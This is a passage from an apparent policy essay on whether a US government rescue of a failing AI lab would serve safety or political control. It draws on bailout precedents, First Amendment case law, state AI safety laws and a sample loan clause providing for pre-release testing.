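| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | September 2008 | Right to buy 79.9 percent of each | None by December 2026 | More than 18 years |

The size of the public's share doesn't explain the difference, because the government owned a larger share of AIG than it has the right to buy in Fannie and Freddie. It also sold its stake in GM gradually. After GM returned to the stock market in 2010, the U.S. Treasury still held about 500 million common shares, about a third of the total, and took three more years to sell them.

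Fannie and Freddie could remain under public control for years. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration expected to address their ownership in 2027 or 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. The investor Michael Burry thinks a settlement could leave existing common shareholders with a tenth or less of their current stake. By November the push for privatization had fallen apart, Pascus (2026) reported in *How the push to privatization fell apart*.

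Bessent's priority is to avoid raising borrowing costs for homebuyers, which suggests that a government finds it hard to leave a company when its backing makes something cheaper for voters. A lab could become similarly hard to leave if schools, hospitals and small businesses relied on its subsidized chatbot, or if the armed forces couldn't replace its models. Without such dependence, GM and AIG are better precedents, and the government left both in less than five years.

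Even the long conservatorship of the mortgage companies has not given one party lasting control. Four presidents have overseen it, and each gave way to an opponent or will have to leave office. But if a coup of the kind Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe were possible, AI could help officials stay in power, and a four-year term could be long enough for them to arrange this. The mortgage companies would then be a poor guide to the effects of an AI rescue.

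### Control that grows without ownership

The government can also gain lasting control of a lab without rescuing it or buying a share. Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, call this "soft nationalization". They expect the United States to respond to each new security concern with whatever measures seem necessary. It might first demand reports on training runs, then restrict who can buy a model, and later vet the lab's staff or decide how the lab uses its computing power. Each measure may be modest, but together they could give officials authority over most major decisions while investors still owned the company.

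Cheng and Katzke think a complete takeover is unlikely except as a last resort. The US government generally favors private competition, and some labs belong to companies worth trillions of dollars whose other businesses depend on the labs. Officials can usually get what they want without compensating the owners or running a chatbot business. They might want a great deal of control over AI for weapons and cyber operations but very little over AI for customer service.

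A possible objection is that this treats AI too much like other technologies. If officials came to believe that machines much smarter than people were imminent, they might overcome the legal and financial obstacles very quickly. Cheng and Katzke expect officials to take several years to become that alarmed, and to try smaller measures in the meantime. But a sudden disaster or a rescue could shorten the process.

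An essay in The Cairo Review describes a similar path in three stages, in which the government gains visibility through reports and tests, then a say over particular releases, and finally classified development work and priority over computing capacity. The essay considers the first stage partly complete and concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway". It also cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions possible nationalization of "artificial superintelligence", but interprets the provision as contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

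These stages might not give the White House full control. Reports suggest that Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, alerted officials to the reported weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5. The Cairo Review therefore expects labs, cloud companies and the government to share power over releases. A large cloud company could object to an official's demand, but it could also help the government enforce one against a lab that resisted.

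If soft nationalization is already happening, critics should not blame a rescue for control that the government would have gained anyway. But a rescue would let the government gain that control faster, because officials could put reporting duties, release approvals and priority access into one contract. Without a rescue, different agencies introduce measures over months or years, and a lab can challenge them separately, as Anthropic did with the two supply chain designations.

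The smaller measures may also outlast the rescue. By the time a lab repays a loan, its staff may hold security clearances and work on classified versions of its models. The government could also sell all its shares and still be the lab's most important customer.

### The concentration that already exists

Without a rescue, a lab's executives and investors would still hold a great deal of power. A private lab decides who gets a new model and when to release it. Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos, and voters had no say. The public also can't remove a lab's executives if they choose badly.

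Even people inside a company can have trouble removing its chief executive. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back with a largely new board. The employees could check the directors, but they used that power to restore the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the company.

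Lab leaders could also exploit the opportunities that Davidson and his coauthors describe. A chief executive can use a model before anyone outside the company has heard of it, and can influence its training without persuading a general or a government department. A state usually has more weapons and legal authority, while a lab understands its own models better. Each could use its advantage to stop the other, which is a good reason to worry about an arrangement that unites them.

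The companies' plans to share their wealth don't settle who holds this power. In October, Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a fund that it would own. The board could choose to give the fund another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). If each rise is counted from the previous level, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, which would bring the fund to 15 percent.

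That could do a lot of good, but the company had not yet explained who would choose the beneficiaries or how open the process would be. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that Anthropic had ruled out spending the money on lobbying or political gifts. This removes one obvious way to turn the fund into political influence, but a large donor can still influence universities and charities.

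Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's plan by recommending that it give the shares directly to the public. He also promised one share of his rocket company SpaceX to every child in America. The National valued that pledge at about $10.7 billion, or roughly 1 percent of a trillion-dollar fortune. Unlike the beneficiaries of Anthropic's fund, recipients would control their own shares, but with one share each they would have almost no influence over SpaceX.

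Governments can also have a stake in privately owned labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment firm, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round earlier in 2026. If Washington refused to rescue a lab, a foreign state's fund might supply the money, perhaps with conditions. Americans would probably have a harder time learning those conditions than the terms of a loan that Congress approved.

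Public ownership can make a company easier to watch. The Treasury told the public how many GM shares it had sold and when it expected to finish, for example in *Treasury Announces Updated Timing on Exit of GM Investment*. A congressional committee attacked the rescue on the day it ended. Few private shareholders face that kind of questioning. Courts can also review what the government does as an owner, though this can take more than a decade. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld an award of about $812 million to shareholders of Fannie and Freddie over a 2012 decision to direct the companies' profits to the Treasury, Asianet Newsable reported.

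This scrutiny depends on the government keeping and publishing full records, which it has not done for its recent stakes. A lab listed on a stock exchange has to publish accounts and disclose serious risks whether or not the government owns a stake. A rescue would therefore add most to public oversight at a lab that is still privately held, as OpenAI was at the end of 2026.

### When a rescue spreads power

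Whether a rescue concentrates or spreads power depends first on who would otherwise get the lab. If the likely buyer is a large technology company with a strong lab of its own, a short loan preserves an independent competitor. If a bankruptcy court would otherwise divide the computers among many buyers and the researchers would start several new companies, the same loan would prevent power from spreading.

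Whether a rescue concentrates power depends partly on who gains from the government's new rights. Suppose the Treasury lends money to a lab for three years, lets it sell to anyone, and shares test results with the White House and both parties in Congress at the same time. The president gains little over his opponents. If he instead receives a veto over releases and a private six-month head start on each model, the loan strengthens the presidency against the rest of the government as well as the lab's competitors. Trusts and voting limits could weaken his influence as a shareholder, but they would not take away the head start.

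A rescue is also safer when several labs are close behind the one in trouble. If the government controls one of five similar labs, the other four can expose a biased chatbot or warn of a danger the government has hidden. But if the rescued lab is a year ahead, nobody else may be able to check what its models can do. A government would have the most reason to rescue that lab and the most to gain from keeping its models to itself.

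## Whether law and ownership rules can keep conditions to safety

A rescue contract could avoid giving the government dangerous powers, such as a veto over releases or early private access to new models. But the officials who write the contract may want those powers, and the lab may be too short of money to object. Protection then has to come from judges, who can strike down a condition after the lab has signed it, or from rules that limit what officials may ask for.

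### Conditions on speech

The First Amendment stops the government from telling people what to say. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government sometimes can't get the same result by attaching a speech rule to a grant or loan, even if it had no duty to offer the money. But a recipient who dislikes a condition usually has to turn the money down.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred clinics from advocating abortion in family planning projects funded by the government. It did so because a clinic could still advocate abortion in a separate project with other money. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law withholding federal funds from universities that didn't give military recruiters the same access as other employers. Some law schools had wanted to keep the recruiters away because the armed forces excluded openly gay people.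 The Court reasoned that Congress could have required the schools to admit recruiters even if it gave the schools no money.

The government lost the third case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had offered billions of dollars to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups wanted to stay neutral because they worked with prostitutes to prevent infections. The law already barred them from spending federal money to promote prostitution, so the pledge had to go further than that. The Court struck it down 6–2, distinguishing conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program.

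A rescue loan for a lab might include the clause "the company's models shall be ideologically neutral in all products". The precedents suggest different results for that clause than for others officials might want.

| Loan clause | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers in the copies that agencies use | *Rust* | Valid |
| Neutral answers in all products | *Alliance for Open Society* | Probably invalid, if the answers count as speech |
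| A public statement that the company opposes "woke" AI | *Alliance for Open Society* | Invalid |
| New models for the military first | *FAIR* | Valid |
| Outside testing before release | *FAIR* | Probably valid |

The clause on all products is the hardest to judge. Congress probably couldn't order every chatbot in the country to be neutral, so *FAIR* doesn't help the government. Its lawyers would argue instead that the program is the company's survival, and that no product falls outside it because the loan pays for the wages and computing power behind them all. The U.S. Supreme Court has admitted that the line between conditions inside and outside a program is "hardly clear", because a government can describe its program so broadly that the program includes the condition, but it said that Congress can't always escape the First Amendment that way. A lab with millions of paying subscribers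 could point to money of its own, as the HIV groups could, and would have a stronger case than a lab that depends almost entirely on the loan.

The government could also argue that the HIV groups had to voice an official opinion, whereas a company required to keep its model neutral would not. This argument is weaker because neutrality has no agreed definition. The president's order on "woke" AI gives only left-wing ideas as examples of bias, so a clause that borrowed its wording would appear to favor one side.

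A lab challenging a rescue condition wouldn't have to prove that the government had forced it to accept the condition. Justice Scalia's dissent in the HIV case suggested that a condition might be unconstitutional only if it was irrelevant to the program or if the recipient had no real choice but to accept it. The majority rejected that limit. A lab days from bankruptcy might meet Scalia's test anyway, because it could hardly refuse a rescue.

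The doctrine offers much less protection against other political conditions. *FAIR* was about giving military recruiters access to law schools. The First Amendment also doesn't stop officials from rescuing a friend's lab, unless they refuse another lab because of its speech.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

A lab can win on these precedents only if a court treats a model's answers, or the lab's choices in training it, as somebody's speech. The nearest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent the cases back to lower courts without a final ruling on the laws. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own rules, and that a state can't override those choices to create what it considers a better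 balance of views.

A lab that trains a model on a written document of values, as Anthropic does, makes a similar choice. But unlike a platform, which selects posts that people wrote, a chatbot composes text that nobody at the company has read. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett wondered whether a platform would still be making a protected choice if it left the judgment about content to an AI system. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that the chatbot's output was speech, and the question is still unsettled.

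A lab that won this argument could also use it against safety rules. If releasing a model counts as publishing, an order to delay the release could look like censorship in advance, which courts rarely allow. The government could reply, with good reason, that its tests measure how much a model helps with weapons, not its opinions. The lab's lawyers would still have an argument that they would lack if courts treated the model simply as a product.

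Officials might also pressure the companies a lab does business with. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a gun rights group alleged that a New York regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may criticize speech but may not coerce a third party into suppressing it. An official who told a lab's cloud supplier to cut off computing power until the chatbot changed its answers would be doing much the same. *Vullo* therefore helps most when officials make demands outside the loan contract, because the government can describe a demand written into a loan the lab signed as a bargain.

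### Who would sue

A lab that accepts a neutrality clause has little reason to challenge it. Its managers signed to get the money, the lender may control the next installment, and a court that struck out the clause might also put the rest of the loan in doubt.

The rescue of AIG shows how hard it is for anyone else to sue when the rescued company won't. In 2008 AIG's board agreed to give the government a controlling stake in exchange for a loan from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A large shareholder, a company run by AIG's former chief executive, sued, and in 2013 the board declined to join the lawsuit. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no legal authority to take the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because they would have lost their money in a bankruptcy anyway. Two years later an appeals court threw out his ruling on the Fed's authority because the claim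 belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to bring it.

Users of a rescued lab's chatbot would have trouble showing that the government had harmed them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected their case because they couldn't trace the removals to the officials. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating content, just as a lab can usually find its own reasons for retraining a model.

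Employees might have a better chance of being allowed to sue, depending on how the money reaches them. The U.S. District Court's *Opinion and Order on Summary Judgment* (2025), in a dispute over Harvard's research funding, let faculty groups sue because the grants named professors and paid for their laboratories. A New York court had rejected a similar suit by faculty groups at Columbia, where the evidence showed that agencies had dealt only with the university. The groups also hadn't shown that it mattered to their members who paid for the work. An AI company pays its engineers' salaries, so they seem more like the Columbia faculty. The best plaintiff might be a competitor that applied for the same loan, refused the clause and didn't get the money.

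### The Harvard case as a test

In April 2025 a federal antisemitism task force sent Harvard a letter demanding changes to admissions, academics and campus protests. When Harvard refused, the government froze more than $2.2 billion in research grants. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled against the government in September, finding "retaliation, unconstitutional conditions" and other violations, according to the university association ACE (2025). *Judgment* (Burroughs, 2025), the order that followed, restores the grants and permanently forbids the government to refuse Harvard new ones in retaliation for protected speech.

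The government told the U.S. District Court that the April letter was only "the starting bid in a negotiation" and so had no legal effect for a judge to review. That argument would be useful to officials in a rescue. If courts accepted it, a lab couldn't challenge a demand before signing because the demand was only an offer, and would find it hard to challenge it afterward because the lab had agreed.

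On appeal, the government focused on which court should hear the case. Its lawyer, Michael Velchik, told the First Circuit on October 5, 2026, that "there's no First Amendment right to money", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). He argued that Harvard's rights came from its grant contracts, and that only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears demands for money from the government, could order payment. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation, not a refund. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* reported that Clement also said the government accepted the lower court's authority over the letters that froze the money and disputed only its authority over the letters that ended the grants.

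The Harvard Crimson described the three judges as skeptical of the government. But one of them, Joshua Dunlap, pressed Clement on whether Burroughs had in effect ordered a payment, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026). Payments had resumed by then. The court hadn't ruled by November 20, when Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) surveyed these disputes.

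Researchers at the University of California have had more success with a similar claim. Federal agencies searched grant proposals for words such as "diversity" and canceled the awards they found. The researchers complained that the search caught a project about leaf diversity. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the government may choose which programs to fund but probably can't cancel individual grants in an existing program because of the recipients' views. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on November 16, with no noted dissent. The government had argued that it acts as a "patron" when it funds speech and may favor the views it likes.

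The Supreme Court's refusal doesn't mean it agrees with the Ninth Circuit. The ruling is preliminary, and Legal 500 notes that another appeals court lifted an injunction against the same two presidential orders. Researchers without a free speech claim also have to take their cases to the Court of Federal Claims. Still, by December 2026, recipients who could show that officials had punished them for a viewpoint had a good record of keeping their money.

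These cases protect a lab better after a rescue has begun than when it signs the agreement. Harvard and the California researchers lost grants that agencies had already awarded under established programs. A lab asking for its first loan has no award to lose and may be the only applicant, so the government can more plausibly defend its terms as a patron's choice about what to fund. If an official later withheld the second installment because the lab's chatbot had criticized the president, the lab would be in a position much like Harvard's. But Harvard had an endowment of more than $50 billion to draw on during the nearly five months it waited for its first ruling, and a lab that needed a rescue would have no comparable reserve.

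### A closed list in a statute

Congress could keep most of these questions out of court by passing a law that authorizes rescue loans and lists every condition officials may attach. A clause requiring chatbots to be neutral would then be invalid if the law didn't list it, whether or not a model's answers are speech.

The pandemic relief law of 2020 only partly limited the conditions officials could attach to loans. It set conditions for loans to airlines, including limits on executive pay and share buybacks, and it barred officials from making a loan depend on whether an airline reopened talks with its unions. But it let the Treasury add other terms. Even if a law listed every permitted condition, a desperate company may volunteer what officials can't demand, as Skydance did when it promised viewpoint diversity at CBS. A law would therefore have to stop officials from accepting such promises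 as well as from asking for them.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They won at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). They can pass an ordinary bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need up to six Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would be about 35 votes short of overriding him in the House and up to 13 short in the Senate.

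Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The most likely opening for a deal is the annual spending bills, which NPR counts among the bills both parties have to pass. Congress could add a rider that bars agencies from spending money to impose a content rule through any loan or share purchase. Such riders usually last only a year, but Congress can renew them. If a rescue needed new money, Congress could also refuse to provide it without a closed list of conditions.

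The administration may not need new money for a rescue, because it may be able to use existing grants, as it did with Intel. A useful statute would therefore have to cover existing loan and investment powers, and Trump would have more reason to veto a statute that did.

Democrats might also want a list of their own political conditions. Divided government makes such a list less likely to become law, because it would need support from both parties. Neither party knows who will be president after January 2029, so both have some reason to accept limits that would also bind an opponent.

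### Trusts, pledges and ring-fenced funds

A government that takes shares in a company can give up the voting rights. In the 2008 bank rescue, the Treasury took preferred shares that normally carried no vote, but it could name two directors if a bank missed six quarterly dividends. A similar provision in the rescue of an AI lab would give officials control rights just when the lab was in trouble again.

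A government can also have trustees vote its shares. In January 2009 the New York Fed put the government's AIG stake in the AIG Credit Facility Trust, which lasted until 2011. Three trustees controlled the votes on behalf of the Treasury, so neither the Treasury nor the Fed could choose AIG's directors by voting the shares. However, the Fed had picked the trustees, and as AIG's lender it kept a say over major decisions that the trust couldn't affect. When the public learned in March 2009 that AIG was paying large bonuses, Treasury officials pressed the company to cut them and the House voted to tax them at 90 percent.

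A trust that held the government's shares would protect a lab from officials who wanted to use the government's votes, but not from the government's other powers over the company. It wouldn't have protected Nvidia, where Trump got Jensen Huang reinstated without needing a shareholder vote. "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," he told CNBC afterward, The Business Times reported.

The Obama administration relied on a public pledge instead. In June 2009, as GM entered bankruptcy, it published principles for managing the government's shares in rescued companies. The government could set conditions at the start, but after that it would act like a commercial investor, put no government employees on the board, stay out of daily operations, and vote only on matters such as electing directors or approving a merger. It would sell its shares as soon as practical.

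The administration had promised to leave GM's business decisions to its managers, but members of Congress had not. Within days of GM's bankruptcy filing, Representative Barney Frank persuaded the company to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his district. GM and Chrysler also planned to drop more than 2,000 dealers, who had supporters in nearly every congressional district. In December 2009 Congress used a spending bill to give the dealers a right to arbitration, and GM later offered to reinstate more than 600 of them. The dealers may have deserved a hearing, since the special inspector general found that the Treasury had pushed GM to close dealerships faster, but Congress still overrode a business decision. Congress could just as easily ignore a president's pledge to leave a rescued AI lab alone, and a later president could withdraw it.

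Kalash would combine several of these protections. The fund holding the non-voting stake would be independent of any ministry that regulates AI companies, buys from them or uses their models. Any directors the fund appointed would be independent, with a narrow duty to protect the investment. Agencies would still buy AI through open competition and keep records that auditors could check, and the company would get no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law.

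Kalash cites Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil-linked investments, as a model for sharing the returns. With such a fund, the official negotiating a military contract with a lab would not also control its shares. But annual checks would give millions of voters an interest in the lab's profits, and they might complain to politicians if a safety delay threatened the next payment.

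### Testers, applicants and side agreements

Independent testing can also limit officials by letting testers decide whether a model is dangerous. The government's AI testing center already evaluates some models before release, with the labs' agreement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a proposal by OpenAI to make such tests mandatory and finds several weak points. The tester couldn't block a release, and the company could go ahead if the tester missed a deadline. A yearly audit would check the company mainly against its own safety framework. There are also no certified assessors and no agreed ways to measure some hazards, including loss of human control. Anthropic has proposed a stronger system in which the government could stop or reverse the release of a model that fails.

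Khan suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than private ones. Khan means independent of the companies, but in a rescue the tester also needs to be independent of the government as lender, and an agency whose head the president can fire at will isn't. A private tester with a fixed contract, paid in advance, would be less exposed to pressure from officials, but it might hope for future work from the AI company. The Federal Aviation Administration faced a similar problem when it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other.

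To limit favoritism, the government could offer the same terms to every company that meets published criteria. Congress adopted a version of this rule after the Federal Reserve used its emergency powers to rescue AIG in 2008. The Fed can now use those powers only through a broad program open to at least five companies, and it can't lend to an insolvent one. A program for American frontier labs would barely meet the five-company minimum, since Sacks and Khan both estimate that there are about five such labs. Officials could also write criteria that only one struggling lab would want to meet. Still, a standing program would help a lab in court, because the Ninth Circuit gave more protection to applicants in an existing program than to people asking the government to start one.

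Secret promises would defeat all these rules. The 2008 bank rescue law made the Treasury publish a description and price for each asset it bought within two business days. A rescue law for AI could set the same deadline for publishing every agreement between the company and any official, and declare unpublished agreements void. The company could then break a secret promise without legal consequences, though it might keep the promise anyway if it expected to need another loan.

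The last protection is an end date. The rescues of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had none, and the government still controls both companies. The safety duties and the government's control need separate end dates, because a single date for the whole agreement would end both at once. The pandemic law is a precedent for duties that outlast a loan, since it kept the limits on airline buybacks in force for a year after repayment.

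### When insulation prevents enforcement

Rules that stop officials from meddling with a lab can also stop them from enforcing safety. The GM principles kept the government out of the company's daily operations, but a lab might count the release of a new model as daily operations. A director with a duty to protect the government's investment would have reason to vote against a costly delay. A closed list of permitted conditions may also fail to cover a hazard that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote it.

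If a rescue contract lets officials stop any release they consider unsafe, they can use that power to demand favors. Suppose each day of delay costs a lab $100 million. An official who can hold up a model indefinitely can threaten its entire value, and the owners might change their chatbot's answers on immigration to avoid that loss. If the contract limits a hold to 14 days unless a test finds a problem, the official can threaten a loss of at most $1.4 billion. To hold the model longer, the official would need a tester to report a problem in writing.

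Enforcing a safety condition takes less discretion than meddling does. Someone has to establish a fact, such as how much a model helps a novice break into a network, and the contract can settle in advance what happens next. Officials need wide discretion only for hazards that don't yet have a test. Khan warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence, especially by the most technically capable companies. She points out that binding federal rules normally change only after public notice and comment. A rescue contract could allow a short emergency hold and leave permanent new conditions to a public rule for all labs.

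Officials could also protect a company they favor by ignoring a violation, so the penalty shouldn't depend on their decision. A third party could hold some of the company's shares in escrow, and the company would forfeit them when the tester reported a violation. Even a company without cash could pay this penalty.

### A sample clause

The following terms would let a tester stop a dangerous model without letting officials edit a chatbot.

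1. The company shall give the tester full access to each new frontier model at least 30 days before releasing it.
2. The tester shall measure how far the model helps people make biological or chemical weapons or break into computer networks, and whether it evades human control. The tester shall publish its methods and limits before it receives the model.
3. If a result exceeds a limit, the company shall not release the model until the tester confirms that new safeguards have solved the problem. If the tester suspects one of these hazards but cannot yet measure it, it may delay the release once, for up to 14 days, and shall publish its reasons.
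4. An escrow agent shall hold 10 percent of the company's shares. If the tester certifies that the company has broken paragraph 1 or 3, the agent shall transfer the shares to an independent public trust. No official may prevent the transfer.
5. No federal official may use this loan, or the prospect of more support, to influence what the models say about political, social or historical subjects, whom the company employs, or the terms on which any agency uses its models.
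6. Any promise that the company makes to an official in connection with this loan is void unless the lender publishes it within two business days.
7. These paragraphs last for ten years, even if the company repays early. The lender's other rights over the company end when it repays.

Under these terms, an official who disliked the chatbot's answers on immigration couldn't delay the next model by calling them a safety problem, because political opinions are not among the listed hazards. The Pentagon could still buy the lab's models, but it would have to negotiate the purchase separately from the rescue. If the tester found that a model could break into networks, the release would stop even if the president wanted it before an election.

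The tester would have a lot of power, so how it is appointed matters more than anything else in the clause. The lender and the company could each reject candidates, and neither could dismiss the tester during its term without proving misconduct. The limits for loss of control would be rough at first, since there is no agreed way to measure it. The company could appeal a finding to a second laboratory, but the model should stay unreleased during the appeal.

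Paragraph 5 would be the hardest to enforce. An official in another department could say that the Treasury's contract didn't bind him, and a lab hoping for more money might not complain. A lab that did sue might end up in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order officials to stop. Congress would therefore have to put the paragraph into law, give district courts the power to enforce it, and let employees and rejected applicants sue as far as the Constitution allows.

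## Weighing the safety leverage against the political risk

Whether a conditional rescue of an AI lab is a good idea depends on what would happen without it. If officials were going to give the lab money anyway, requiring it to test its models would be nearly pure gain. If the lab would otherwise go through bankruptcy while Congress passed a testing law for the whole industry, a rescue would add political risk and very little safety.

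| Option | Safety duties it could bring | Opening for political demands | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rescue | Testing, security and training limits at one lab | Wide, unless a statute narrows it | Officials choose the terms |
| Unconditional rescue | None | Unwritten favors | The public gets nothing enforceable |
| Bankruptcy | None | Approval of a buyer | A buyer may drop the lab's safety promises |
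| General safety law | Whatever a majority will pass, for every lab | Narrower, since one rule binds friends and opponents | Slow, and may not pass |

### Money without conditions

Some critics think an unconditional rescue has already begun. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers and government help selling American AI abroad. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that a bailout was "arguably already underway". Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer add that over the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission signaled an exemption for some data center debt, which makes risky loans easier to package and sell. Most of this is ordinary subsidy under Block's definition because the companies weren't failing, but labs can benefit from all of it without agreeing to any tests.

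Government help can also reach a lab through its suppliers. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, points to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and owes about $50 billion. Insuring $10 million of its debt against default recently cost about $1.3 million a year (1,314 basis points). If the government rescued CoreWeave, the labs that rent its computers would keep their supply without agreeing to any conditions. Officials could make CoreWeave rent only to labs that accept outside testing, but a solvent lab could go to another cloud company.

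A conditional rescue costs taxpayers about as much as an unconditional one and encourages about as much reckless investment, so the choice between them depends only on the conditions. An unconditional rescue also carries political risk, since a grateful lab may soften its chatbot's answers without being asked. If the terms were written and public, outsiders could at least compare them with the lab's behavior.

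### Letting the lab fail

The Open Markets Institute wants the government to "do nothing" for an AI company near bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, a company can hold off its creditors while it restructures its debts. The institute thinks this would be enough for a technology company, which, unlike a bank, holds no deposits. It wants public money to go to retirees, utility customers and insurance policyholders instead. Afterward, it wants the government to tighten the rules on companies that finance their own customers and make large private companies disclose as much as listed ones.

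The institute also warns that a rescue may not work. The federal government bailed out the airlines after September 11, 2001, yet nearly every major carrier except Southwest later went bankrupt, sold itself to a rival, or both. If a rescued lab failed anyway, the public would lose its money and probably most of the safety duties.

But Chapter 11 brings in no new cash. By its own forecasts, OpenAI would lose more than $5 billion a month from 2028 to 2030, so it would have to find a lender during the bankruptcy or shrink at once. Shrinking might make it less dangerous, because the company would probably cut large training runs. A sale is more worrying, because a bankruptcy judge mainly protects creditors and the highest bidder for the model weights may not be the most careful one. The institute has no plan for this, which is consistent with its view that there is no evidence superintelligence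 is attainable.

The paper does recommend that regulators stop the technology giants from buying failed labs cheaply. That would protect competition, but it would also strengthen the bargaining position of any government that offered a rescue. In the earlier example, blocking the $25 billion buyer would raise the maximum cost of the conditions the owners would accept from $15 billion back to $35 billion, unless another buyer came forward.

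### What a legislature can require

States have already imposed some safety duties on labs without lending them money. Illinois went furthest in 2026, with a law that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must check the developer's compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor can see unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes with redactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the state screens auditors for conflicts of interest, and that California and New York also regulate frontier developers but don't require such an audit.

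An annual audit shows whether a company follows its own safety framework and the law. It doesn't test each new model before release, and a lab may release several models between audits. A rescue could still add such tests and a right to delay a model that fails. It would add much less to paperwork, incident reporting and audits.

Congress might weaken the state laws or build on them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, but her Republican co-author hadn't agreed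 to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup puts the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

They would then need Trump's signature. At a summit in November he said that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. But he told an interviewer that he had no problem with guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, according to *چراغ سبز ترامپ برای همکاری با دموکراتها در حوزه هوش مصنوعی*, from the Iranian agency Mehr News, which cites Reuters. A federal testing law before 2029 is therefore possible but can't be relied on.

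Where such a law can pass, it serves safety better than a rescue. It binds every lab, which addresses Anthropic's complaint about pausing alone, and no lab can escape it by repaying a loan. The safety case for a rescue depends on it imposing duties that legislatures can't pass in time.

### A rough calculation

The expected safety gain from a rescue's conditions is

*w* × *e* × *n* × *S*,

where *w* is the chance that officials write safety terms, *e* is the chance that somebody enforces them, *n* is the share of the benefit that the public couldn't get another way, and *S* is the benefit if all the terms work. The expected political harm is

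*p* × *m* × *H*,

where *p* is the chance that officials write political terms, *m* is the share of those terms that the state couldn't impose anyway, and *H* is the harm if all of them take effect. *S* and *H* must be in the same units, such as dollars.

The two cases below differ only in how well the law protects the rescue from political interference and how enforceable it makes the safety terms. All the numbers are assumptions. The earlier evidence helps show which way each one should move, but not its exact value.

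| Input | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms written (*w*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Safety wins officials little credit, but federal AI contracts include some safety notices |
| Safety terms enforced (*e*) | 0.4 | 0.7 | Regulators were more lenient toward government-owned plants |
| Not obtainable otherwise (*n*) | 0.7 | 0.7 | Illinois will require audits without a rescue |
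| Political terms written (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.2 | The March purchasing draft and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" order |
| Not imposable anyway (*m*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but Nvidia's board gave way to the president |

With weak safeguards, the gain is 0.14*S* (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7) and the harm is 0.30*H* (0.6 × 0.5). The conditions do more good than harm only if *S* is more than about 2.1 times *H*. With strong safeguards, the gain rises to about 0.25*S* and the harm falls to 0.10*H*, so *S* only has to be more than about 0.4 times *H*.

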